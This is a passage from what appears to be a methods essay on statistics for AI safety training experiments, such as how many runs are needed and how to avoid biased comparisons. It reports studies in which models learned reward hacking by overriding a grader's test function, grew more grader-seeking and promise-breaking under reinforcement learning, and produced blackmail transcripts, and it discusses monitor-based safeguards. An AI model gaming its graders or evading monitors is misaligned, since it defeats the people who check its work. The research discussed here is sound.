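*A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of this work, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, such as the passage. For a claim about a training method, that unit is the run. Miller's formulas treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and the models as fixed. An interval clustered by question therefore describes how the score might change with different questions, but not with another training run.

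In the worked example, clustering by question would understate the uncertainty slightly more than pooling does. If all three runs answer the same 100 equally hard questions, clustering by question gives a standard error of about 0.022, compared with 0.026 for pooling. A run with a high rate raises the average on every question equally, so differences between runs don't appear as differences between questions.

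Resampling questions has the same limitation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this about its own bootstrap, which resamples test questions while holding the trained models fixed. The paper adds a separate term for variation between seeds. For set-ups trained only once, it uses the spread from set-ups with several seeds. This is better than leaving the term out, but it assumes that all the set-ups are equally variable, which could be badly wrong if only some of them produce break-out runs.

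Researchers can use runs as the clusters in Miller's formula, but the formula works best with many clusters. With three equally large runs, it gives a standard error about 18% too small, because it in effect divides by the number of runs instead of that number minus one, as the usual estimate of spread does. Computing one score per run and applying the textbook formula to those scores is simpler, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends this as the default.

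### Checkpoints, and one run of o3

Checkpoints from the same run are not independent either, since each is trained from the weights of the one before, so ten checkpoints are ten measurements of one run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) handles this by giving each run its own baseline in the statistical model, or by clustering standard errors by run. A series of checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared in one run, but not whether it would appear in another.

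This limits what we can learn from a study of OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run without safety training to find out how far the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader, the program that scores its answers, would reward.

To measure this, they trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite; in the other's, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the grader's wishes must carry more weight than the users'. The team did this for three coding styles and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.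 On average, the grader's influence grew over the run.

They also tested honesty with two kinds of documents. In the first, the grader favored completing the task at all costs and the leadership favored honesty. The second reversed these preferences. The late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time with the first kind and 9% with the second. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

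| Part of the study | How often the team repeated it |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning of o3 | One run, measured at four checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning on the documents | Once per setting |
| Check on the fine-tuning noise | Five times for one setting, on a smaller model with an earlier recipe |
| Coding-style result for o3 | Three styles and 14 sets of tasks |
| Honesty result for o3 | Two tasks, using the same fine-tuned models |
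| Transcripts | About 300 per fine-tuned model on each task |

The paper and OpenAI's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, both describe the honesty effect as replicating on a second evaluation. The second evaluation is useful evidence that the effect does not depend on one task, but it involved no new training.

The paper gives a probability of 1.000 that the grader's influence over each of the other three parties increased between the early and late checkpoints. This calculation accounts only for the uncertainty from having a finite number of transcripts. The same method gives a probability of 0.980 that users' influence increased relative to the EU law, a control comparison in which the average gap moved much less. There may have been a small real shift, but the calculation may also be overconfident because it leaves out variation between fine-tuning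 runs.

Fine-tuning noise is still an unlikely explanation for the honesty result, so the two checkpoints probably do differ. In the check with five repeats, the final rates of the measured coding style ranged only from 82% to 86%. Højmark and colleagues call this spread a lower bound, because any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their documents. But the gap in promise-breaking grew from 16 to 78 points. Even if each of the four fine-tuned models behind that comparison had an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 62-point change would be about two standard errors.

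It is much less certain that reinforcement learning generally makes models more reward-seeking, because the o3 evidence comes from a single run, as the team acknowledges. Two reward-hacking models trained separately by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provide some support. In one coding-style test, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for a hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. These are different training runs on different models, but they rewarded blatant cheating, so they cannot be counted as repeats of the o3 run.

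### When the transcript is the right unit

The transcript is the right unit for a claim about one particular trained model. With about 300 transcripts, the 87% promise-breaking rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, which is fair for that fine-tuned model on that task. A single model can also be enough to prove that a behaviour is possible.

The same applies when researchers change something after training, such as the system prompt. If they randomly assign one of two prompts to each conversation with a finished model, the conversation is the experimental unit. Biologists have argued over a similar case, in which each mouse receives the same treatments several times. Lazic and colleagues counted every treatment as a separate observation, but *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to them, argues that this can produce too many false positives if the aim is to learn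 about more than that one mouse. Likewise, a prompt that works on one trained model may not work on another model trained with the same recipe.

Transcripts from one model can also be related, because several may answer the same question. Miller gives an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but even unlimited answers cannot cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Jose and Stastny's 100 blackmail transcripts per run all come from one scenario, so they give a good estimate of how often the model misbehaves in that scenario but much weaker evidence about how it would respond to other opportunities for blackmail.

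## What can one, two or three runs show?

Three runs per condition are enough to detect a difference that appears in almost every run, but far too few to show that an unwanted behaviour is rare or that one safeguard prevents it more often than another. Some of these limits follow from counting alone, so better models or software would not remove them.

### Limits that follow from counting

In a permutation test with three runs in each condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Suppose all three runs without a safeguard hack and none of the three runs with it do. This is the most extreme split possible, but swapping the labels gives an equally large gap in the other direction. A two-sided test counts both, so p = 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest p-value three runs against three can produce. With five against five there are 252 splits, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/252,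 or about 0.008.

A t-test can give much smaller p-values because it assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. If three runs hack at rates of 78, 79 and 80% and three others at 0, 1 and 2%, the t-test gives a p-value below one in a million. That p-value is reliable only if three similar scores are enough to estimate how widely runs vary, and they aren't if an occasional run behaves very differently.

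Three clean runs also can't rule out a high chance of a bad run. If each run independently has a chance q of going bad, all three stay clean with probability (1 − q)³, which is about 5% when q is 63%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on q is therefore about 63%.

| Runs per condition | Lowest possible two-sided p-value | Upper bound on the chance of a bad run after seeing none | Chance of seeing none if one run in five goes bad |
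| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 78% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 26% | 11% |

It takes 59 clean runs to bring the upper bound below 5%. The bound is based only on those runs, so the true chance is probably lower if many similar training runs have also stayed clean.

Five runs per condition are still few when a behaviour either takes hold or doesn't. If no protected run breaks out, at least four of the five unprotected runs have to do so for p to fall below 0.05, since three gives p = 0.17.

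### Error bars that are too short

A 95% bootstrap interval from three runs always stretches exactly from the lowest observed run to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to redraw three runs from three. One of them picks the lowest run all three times, and another picks the highest all three times. Each has a 3.7% chance of happening, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end.

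If each run is equally likely to land above or below the true mean, all three land on the same side 25% of the time, so the "95%" interval misses the true mean 25% of the time instead of 5%. Break-out runs make this worse. If one run in six breaks out, none of the three does 58% of the time, and the interval then lies near zero with no sign that break-outs occur.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often comparing small groups of runs produces false discoveries. They took 42 runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, repeatedly drew two random groups, and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a significant difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, was only slightly above 5%.

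Colas and colleagues also compared two sets of five runs of the same program, as if they came from different algorithms. Both tests showed a significant difference, with p = 0.031 for Welch's test. They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap, which they advise against using with fewer than 20 runs.

Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic about the bootstrap. They made 200 runs of one Atari algorithm, computed bootstrap intervals from small sets of them, and checked how often the intervals contained the 200-run value. The intervals were too narrow with three runs but reliable from about ten. However, each run covered 26 games, so ten runs gave 260 scores. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs. Many safety experiments have this design.

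A larger check suggests that even ten runs on each of many tasks can be too few. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 simple tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew smaller sets of runs and computed bootstrap intervals. The intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs per algorithm and task, depending on how the tasks were weighted. This standard was strict because the intervals for all the algorithms had to be right at once, so a comparison of two conditions may need fewer runs.

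### Missing a real effect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true effect of a given size. Colas and colleagues calculated it for a comparison of two versions of an algorithm, which explore by adding noise either to the algorithm's actions or to its network's parameters. With five runs of each, the mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test gave p = 0.10. They estimated that the test would miss a gap of this size 51% of the time with five runs and 19% of the time with ten. With ten runs of each, the difference was clear (p = 0.0037).

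Those miss rates are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. By the same method, an ordinary two-sided test would miss the gap about 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten. So a safety team that does five runs per condition and finds no significant loss of performance from a safeguard could easily have missed a large one.

Researchers who use a small pilot to choose the number of runs may also choose too few, because a handful of runs tends to underestimate the standard deviation. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a researcher who underestimates it by 40% plans seven runs when the experiment needs 17. They suggest at least 20 runs for the pilot alone, which is more than most safety experiments have in total.

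### Exaggerating a real effect

When a small experiment detects a real effect, it usually overstates the size. Suppose a safeguard truly lowers the misalignment rate by 0.10 (10 percentage points), and the standard error of the measured difference is 0.15, which is roughly what five or six runs per condition would give if the standard deviation between runs were 0.25.

The measured difference must be at least 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.294, to count as significant. Every significant estimate therefore exaggerates the size of the true effect by a factor of at least 2.9, and by about 3.6 on average. About 4% of significant estimates also have the wrong sign, making a helpful safeguard look harmful. Only one experiment in ten gets a significant result. With three runs per condition, the standard error would be about 0.21, and a significant estimate would be at least four times the size of the true effect.

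Gelman and Carlin developed this kind of calculation in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) after seeing a survey of 2,972 people. In the survey, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on births suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if the difference were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

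The problem nearly disappears in well-powered studies. When a test has an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, statistically significant estimates are only about 12% too large on average.

The calculation requires a realistic guess at the true effect from outside the experiment. That is difficult for a new safety intervention, so the best researchers can do is try a range of plausible effects. Opinions also differ on how seriously to take the method. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, Gelman (2016) recommends it to others but would not typically use it directly, because he prefers not to summarize data by statistical significance at all. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) finds this surprising, because the original paper recommends the calculations much more forcefully.

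This exaggeration occurs only when someone selects results for being significant, such as when a team puts only its significant results in the abstract. If the team reports every comparison regardless of its p-value, some estimates will be too high and others too low, but they will be about right on average.

### When runs either succeed or fail

A small number of runs is especially misleading when outcomes cluster around two values. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms and tested whether the new versions learned better. In one test, MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A run either solves the task, with a score of about −130, or fails with exactly −200.

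The rewritten algorithm averaged −178.6 over three runs, two of which had failed. Over ten runs, eight succeeded and the average was −144.9. If 80% of runs succeed in the long run, these are the possible results from three:

| Successful runs | Mean score | How often it would happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −130 | 51% |
| 2 | −153 | 38% |
| 1 | −177 | 10% |
| 0 | −200 | 1% |

The true average would be −144, but no set of three runs could have that average. About half the time, all three runs would succeed and the algorithm would look perfectly reliable.

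Ten runs were enough to settle the MountainCar comparison. The rewritten algorithm succeeded in eight of its ten runs and the original in none, and a permutation test on those results gives p = 0.0007. But Li and colleagues used only three runs for each of their other 25 comparisons. In one of those, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The rewritten algorithm scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, for a mean of 964.7, while the original averaged 6.8. The paper lists this as a 141-fold improvement, although two of the three runs scored below the original's average. The one high score is good evidence that the rewritten algorithm can sometimes learn the task, but three runs give little evidence of how often it does.

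### "Steering RL Training"

A December 2025 study of reward hacking, *Steering RL Training*, also had a two-peaked outcome. The team trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with four billion parameters, on 992 programming problems. The grader called a function named run_tests to check each solution, but the model could replace that function by writing its own with the same name.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. When the team trained it without a safeguard, it learned to hack in every run they observed, usually within 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. In the final evaluation, these models hacked on 79% of their answers. In a baseline condition without the loophole, the rate stayed near zero.

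The team then compared safeguards, with three seeds for each. Most relied on a monitor that flagged suspected hacks. In the "penalty" version, a flagged answer lost reward; in the "screening" version, the training program left flagged answers out of the update. There were five monitors:

- an exact check for hacking
- the same check with some labels deliberately flipped, so that it was 90% accurate
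- a 70% accurate version of the same
- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a second language model acting as a judge

In most runs, either the safeguard almost completely prevented hacking or hacking reached between 40 and 60%. Results with inoculation prompting also varied widely, with low hacking in some runs and almost complete hacking in others.

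#### One break-out run in three

In one comparison, a less accurate monitor seemed to do better. The hacking rate was 0% with penalties based on the probe, which was about 80% accurate during training, and 15% with penalties based on the 90% accurate check. The team suggested that the probe might be picking up early signs of hacking, but said this needed more work.

The 15% average came from one run, the only one of the three with the 90% accurate check that learned to hack. If the other two stayed near zero, that run must have hacked about 45% of the time. So the comparison is between zero of three runs learning to hack and one of three.

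Differences like this are common even when two safeguards are equally good. Five monitors, two ways of using them and three seeds make 30 monitored runs. Five of these, or one in six, ended with hacking above 20%. If both safeguards had that chance per run, the probability of no such runs out of three would be (5/6)³, or 0.58. The probability of exactly one would be 3 × (1/6) × (5/6)², or 0.35. Either safeguard could be the one with none, so a result of 0 against 1 would occur 2 × 0.58 × 0.35, or about 40%, of the time.

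The details of the break-out run are more informative than the average. A hack that the 90% accurate check flagged still earned 0.5 points for correct formatting, while a hack that it missed earned 3.5. Since the check missed one hack in ten, hacking earned 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. The same rewards applied in the two runs that didn't break out, so their outcome may have been luck. This suggests that the penalty is too small, which the team could test by raising it.

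The team also concluded that penalties prevent hacking better than screening does. Hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. If there were 15 runs of each, a permutation test gives p = 0.33, so the count alone is weak evidence. The runs with the exact check add some support, since hacking rose slowly to 0.9% under screening but stayed near zero with penalties.

#### What the t-test compared

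For each of 113 test problems, the team averaged 30 scores, ten from each of the three trained models. They compared these averages with the baseline's on the same problems using a paired t-test, and marked a difference as significant when p was below 0.01.

This tests whether a gap is consistent across problems. It can support the claim that these three models hack more than the three baseline models, including on similar new problems. Treating the result as evidence about the safeguard in general would be pseudo-replication, because three new training runs might not produce the same gap.

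The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose one protected run hacks in 45% of its answers to every problem, while the other two protected runs and all three baseline runs never hack. The protected average will be close to 15% on most problems, and the paired test will give a t-value of about 30, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. With one score per run, the comparison is 0%, 0% and 45% against three zeros, and the t-value is only 1. A permutation test gives p = 1, because the gap between the group averages is the same size whichever run has the high score.

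The team counted a safeguard as successful if hacking was not significantly above the baseline and coding ability was not significantly below it. With this test, one unlucky run can make a safeguard fail, and an unreliable safeguard can pass because hacking happened not to appear in any of its three runs.

The evidence on coding ability is stronger. The team also used one data point per run for this analysis and found that models scored 2.3 percentage points higher on coding with screening than with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Coding scores varied more gradually than hacking rates, so the same number of runs gave more information about them.

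#### How many runs would be enough?

Suppose one safeguard never allows a break-out and another allows one in six runs to break out. A team would need about 46 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in the number of break-outs. *Steering RL Training* puts the cost of its more expensive runs at about $60, so the comparison would cost around $5,500. That is affordable for a model of this size but would become impractical for much larger ones.

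The team warned that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. A 2026 paper on the project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a medical chat environment that partly rewards flattery and again cites variability between training runs as a challenge.

### When one run is enough

A single run can show that a behaviour is possible. *Steering RL Training* includes four variations on the prompt and loophole, with one run each, and the model learned to hack in all of them. This is good evidence that hacking did not depend on the exact wording of the original prompt. In the variation that explained the tests more fully, the final hacking rate was only about 21%, but one run can't show that the fuller explanation lowered the rate.

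How common the behaviour was before training also matters. The untrained model almost never tried to replace the grader's function, so frequent hacking at the end of a run clearly shows that training changed the model. Two of the four variations used different loopholes that the untrained model already exploited occasionally, so a low rate of hacking after training would have been harder to interpret.

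The reverse claim, that training does not cause a behaviour, needs many more runs. If one run does not show the behaviour, the chance that the next run will show it could still be 95%.

One run can also be enough when the result would barely change if the run were repeated. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) defends a single-seed measurement of EAGLE-3, which speeds up a language model by having a small model predict several words ahead. The number of accepted predictions varied little between prompts or sampling settings, and Verma estimated that the result was accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

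That argument works because Verma measured a finished system, not a training method. Verma therefore rejects a single seed as evidence of a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, or of a training method's stability. Verma also retracted an earlier single-seed claim that storing a model's weights in a compressed four-bit format caused no loss of quality, because runs with more seeds did not support it.

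Some systems are so consistent that one run is enough. The original MountainCar algorithm scored exactly −200 in all ten runs, so any one of them would have given the same answer. But researchers usually need several runs, or good evidence from similar systems, to know that a system is this consistent.

A few runs can be enough if the effect is very large and the untreated runs are consistent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 paper, reports that in two environments, better monitors cut hacking from 70–100% across seeds to 0%. Suppose ten out of ten untreated runs had shown hacking. We could then be 95% confident that the chance of an untreated run finishing without hacking is at most 26%. If a safeguard did nothing, the probability of three treated runs all finishing without hacking would be at most 0.26³, or about 2%.

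The same reasoning supports the broadest result in *Steering RL Training*. Hacking was heavy in all three unprotected runs but ended above 20% in only five of the 30 monitored runs. A permutation test on those counts gives p = 0.01. This is good evidence that monitoring helps, though there are too few runs to rank most of the monitors.

A large gap between two conditions is much less convincing when both occasionally produce a break-out. If every run has a one-in-six chance of a break-out and we compare one run from each condition, exactly one of the two runs will have a break-out 28% of the time.

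Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers with small budgets should put less effort into ranking algorithms and more into controlled experiments on how the algorithms work. Of the empirical papers they surveyed from a major 2022 conference, 91% compared performance and about 35% included such controlled experiments. For reward hacking, a team that can do only a few runs could test whether a larger penalty stops the break-out expected from the reward arithmetic. The team would still need to start from conditions where break-outs are common, because otherwise three runs without one would be unsurprising even if the penalty had no effect.

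## What goes wrong when the compared groups have different numbers of runs?

Researchers can safely compare five runs of one training method with three of another if they chose the number of runs in advance and compare the means. The comparison can badly mislead them if they compare the worst run in each group, pool runs from different environments, or choose the number of runs after seeing some results. Groups also become unequal when runs crash, which raises the further question of how to treat the missing scores.

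### When unequal groups do no harm

The mean of three runs and the mean of thirty are both unbiased estimates of a method's long-run mean, but the mean of three is less precise. If ten runs are available and both methods are equally variable, an even split gives the most precise comparison, and a split of eight and two makes the standard error of the difference 25% larger. Jose and Stastny compared groups of four and five, which barely increases the standard error.

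Unequal groups are sometimes the better design. If one untreated condition serves as the comparison for nine safeguards, it should have about three times as many runs as each safeguard, because its error affects all nine comparisons.

The test has to suit the sizes and spreads of the groups. Welch's test calculates a standard error for each group and then combines them, while the older equal-variance t-test pools the two spreads into one estimate, giving the larger group more weight. Suppose three runs with a safeguard have a standard deviation of 25 points and ten runs without it have one of 5 points. The standard error of the difference is 14.5 points by Welch's method but 7.6 by the older one, so the older test could create an apparent effect. If the standard deviations were swapped, the older method would give 15.0 points instead of Welch's 8.4, and could hide an effect.

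Pairing runs by seed can also waste data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, pairs runs that share a seed number and tests the differences by flipping their signs. If one condition had two runs and the other eight, there would be only two pairs and four sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.5. An ordinary permutation test on all ten runs could give a p-value as low as 1/45, or about 0.02.

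### Results that change with the number of runs

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats each algorithm's runs as random draws from a distribution and compares algorithms by the mean or median of those distributions. These values don't depend on the number of runs, but the highest score in a group tends to rise as runs are added.

Suppose each run has a 20% chance of learning to hack. Runs that learn to do so hack in 50% of their answers, and the others never hack.

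| Runs | Chance that at least one run hacks | Average highest hack rate | Average median | Average mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 24% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% | 1% | 10% |

A safeguard with three runs would, on average, look safer than an identical one with ten if researchers compared the worst run of each, and more dangerous if they compared medians. Of these measures, only the mean has an expected value that doesn't depend on the number of runs.

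The 20% is realistic. *hacktrace* (2026), which studies reward hacking in code generation, lists ten runs for each of two settings. Seven runs hacked in the first setting and two in the second, where they were the sixth and eighth on the list. Someone who stopped after five runs in the second setting would have reported no hacking. The largest gap between the share of solutions passing the visible tests and the share passing all tests would have been 18 points, compared with 85 points over all ten runs.

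Claims that no run showed misalignment have the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that confine bad behaviour to a context marked by an invented word, then rewarded the models for dangerous advice in that context. Misalignment outside the context stayed near zero in every run with one set of documents, but it spread in at least one run with each of the other sets and with inoculation prompting. Readers need the number of runs in each condition to interpret this difference, because a condition with fewer runs has fewer chances to show misalignment.

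Equal numbers of runs would not be enough either, because O'Brien and colleagues compared eight conditions. If each condition had three runs and every run had a 50% chance of failing, there would still be about a 66% chance that at least one condition had no failures. O'Brien and colleagues do publish the results of individual runs, which is the right remedy.

#### The best run

Some researchers defend reporting only the best run because a developer would use that one. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the method under study is then the whole procedure of training several models and keeping the best, so researchers would have to repeat that procedure to measure it. Picking the best run biases scores upward, as picking the best checkpoint does. *Let's Play Again* (2019) notes that the bias also grows when performance is more variable or testing is shorter.

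The bias can account for much of a published improvement. The results for SUNRISE, an Atari algorithm, used the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same selection to the older algorithm DER, using settings that had no effect on training. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER.

#### The median and the interquartile mean

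Researchers usually summarize Atari 100k results with the median of the games' average scores. This median is biased when there are few runs, because the median of noisy averages does not, on average, equal the median of the true averages. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.03 points, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. That difference is about 36% of SPR's average improvement over a competing algorithm, DrQ(ε).

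The size and direction of the bias depend on the algorithm, so it may not cancel even when both groups have five runs. The published results also had unequal numbers of runs, with five for each of three algorithms, ten for SPR and 20 for CURL. The interquartile mean is much less sensitive to the number of runs than the median. Between three and 100 runs, SPR's expected score changed by 0.05 points with the median and by only 0.006 with the interquartile mean.

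That advantage depends on having many games. For a single task, adding one run can change the interquartile mean from an ordinary mean to a trimmed one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) drops a quarter of the runs, rounded down, from each end. With three runs this drops none, with four it drops the highest and the lowest, and with nine it drops two from each end. Hack rates of 0%, 0% and 45% therefore have an interquartile mean of 15%, but adding a fourth run with a rate of 0% lowers it to 0%.

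### Pooling different environments

A plain mean can also mislead if the groups contain different mixtures of runs. Suppose methods A and B both have a hack rate of 0.1 in an easy environment and 0.6 in a hard one. The team has done five easy runs and one hard run with A, but one easy run and five hard runs with B.

| | Easy environment | Hard environment | Mean of all six runs | Mean of the two environments |
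| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.1 (5 runs) | 0.6 (1 run) | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Method B | 0.1 (1 run) | 0.6 (5 runs) | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The pooled means make B look almost three times as bad as A, although the methods are identical. Pooling could also reverse a real difference. If A's true rates were 0.15 and 0.65, A would be worse than B in both environments, but its pooled mean would be only 0.23, still lower than B's.

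Averaging within each environment before averaging across environments removes the bias, but it does not make up for the missing runs. If runs are equally variable in both environments, the standard error for A is 34% larger than it would be with three runs in each. A single hard run also gives no information about how much hard runs vary.

The same problem can arise with prompts, even when the groups have equal numbers of runs. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small model on multiplication with a checker that accepts certain wrong answers. In theory, one idealized form of training makes accepted answers more common but doesn't change the share of them that are wrong on each problem. When the problems are pooled, that share still rises by 0.057.

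Suppose a model gives an accepted answer to one problem 80% of the time, and 5% of those answers are wrong. On a second problem, it gives an accepted answer 10% of the time, and half of those are wrong. The pooled share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.09/0.90, or 10%. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both problems without changing either problem's share of wrong answers, the pooled share rises to 27.5% because the second problem now counts as much as the first. Reporting only the pooled figure could make it look as if training encourages hacking. Li, Pandey and Chen avoid this by calculating the share for each problem before averaging.

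### Adding runs after seeing the results

Adding runs causes problems when researchers decide to add them based on the first results and do so for only some conditions. Otherwise, more data should bring an estimate closer to the truth.

Suppose a safeguard does nothing, so each run has a 20% chance of hacking with or without it. A team does three runs with the safeguard and three without. If any protected run hacks, the team suspects bad luck and adds three more protected runs. It keeps every run and reports the fraction that hacked in each group. This fraction averages 20% for the unprotected runs but only 14.9% for the protected ones.

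The bias arises because extra runs dilute an unlucky start, while a lucky start of zero hacks out of three is reported unchanged. Adding more runs under the same rule increases the bias. If the team went up to 20 runs after a bad start, the protected average would be 11.3%.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula:

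bias of the mean = −(covariance of the mean and the number of runs) / (expected number of runs)

The covariance is positive when high averages tend to come with large groups. In the first version of the example, the covariance is 0.229 and the expected number of runs is 4.46, so the bias is −0.051, or about −5 percentage points.

Adding runs to conditions that look unclear can have a similar effect. If the team adds three runs whenever the first three disagree about hacking, a condition with a true rate of 20% will have a measured rate of about 15% on average, and one with a true rate of 80% will have a measured rate of about 85%, so the difference between them grows from 60 to 70 points. Reward-hacking scores are rarely bell-shaped. If they were, adding runs because the first ones were widely spread would not bias the mean, since the spread would not indicate whether the mean was too high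 or too low.

Some researchers give extra runs to the methods that look promising. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that this makes the averages too low. Methods with high early scores get more runs, which bring their averages back towards the true value, while methods with low early scores get fewer runs, so their averages tend to stay low. Shin and colleagues object that this result holds only when the method and the stopping point are chosen in advance. Stopping when the scores look high, or reporting whichever method scored highest, pushes the average up, so the total bias can go either way.

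One of their examples applies to a common situation in safety research, where a team keeps training new runs until one hacks, perhaps because it wants an example to study. If each run has a 20% chance of hacking, the team will report a hacking rate of 40% on average.

Repeated testing also produces false discoveries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns about this in AI systems that decide after each experiment whether to continue. If two methods are identical and their scores are roughly normal, a researcher who tests for a difference after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false discovery.

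#### How to add runs fairly

One solution is to add the same number of runs to every group. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* started with three seeds per method, then added six for all five methods in all four environments. The added runs were shorter in three of the environments, so they cover less of the training there. A team that can extend only one condition can report the new runs separately, because the average of the new runs does not depend on chance results in the first batch.

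Another solution is to plan in advance when to add runs. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a permutation test that adds equal batches of runs to the methods still under comparison until it finds a difference or reaches a limit. To keep the overall risk of a false discovery at 5%, the test divides that risk among the planned looks at the data. With six looks, each after a new batch of five runs, the threshold at the first look is 0.83%. Two groups of five runs can meet it only if their scores do not overlap.

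In one demonstration with a limit of 30 runs, AdaStop separated SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah after five runs of each algorithm, but could not separate them on Hopper after 30. Mathieu and colleagues advise a limit of at least 30 runs per method. They warn that very small batches can give wrong results because the test's exact guarantee applies to whole distributions, not means. AdaStop also does not correct the estimated effect size, which tends to be too large when the test stops early.

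### "An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough"

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked how well a model learns to write code when the program checking its answers makes mistakes. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model, on 374 Python problems. For each group of answers to the same problem, the checker had a set probability of reversing all its verdicts. The team then scored the trained models with a correct checker on 90 other problems.

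The main comparison has four runs without noise, three with 5% noise, six with 10%, and four at each of six higher noise levels. The paper lists the seeds in every group, documents additional and repeated runs separately, and states that the team assembled the groups retrospectively, without setting an inclusion rule in advance. Readers therefore know that early results could have influenced which conditions got more runs, a possibility most papers would not have disclosed.

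The safest comparison averages each run's scores at two fixed points late in training, so no run benefits from having more chances at a high score.

| Noise | Runs | Difference from no noise, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

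The evidence that 40% noise does harm is strong. Only the estimates support the claim that noise up to 20% lowers scores by less than one point, since the intervals allow losses of about 3 or 4 points. Plesner and colleagues say so in their abstract. But Li, Pandey and Chen cite the paper for the finding that noise up to 20% leaves scores within one point, and do not mention the intervals.

The paper also reports each run's highest score, which is less reliable. Most of the later noisy runs were evaluated every 10 steps, while the runs without noise were evaluated every 20, and some runs lasted longer. This gave many noisy runs more chances at a high score, which could hide some of the harm. The two methods give similar results at moderate noise levels, but at 50% noise the highest scores average 0.60 and the late scores average 0.36.

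Adding runs for only one of two models reversed another result. In the original comparison at 40% noise, the 8B model scored 0.769 and a 4B model scored 0.804, so the smaller model seemed to cope better with noise. After the team added runs for the 8B model, its average rose to 0.817. The team draws no conclusion about model size from either version.

The team would need many more runs to show that noise lowers scores by less than one point. The late scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs. If noise had no effect, about 25 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss. If the true loss were 0.6 points, as measured at 20% noise, the same chance would require about 150 runs per condition. Each run takes about 64 hours on an H100 GPU.

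## What happens to crashed runs, failed gradings and excluded results?

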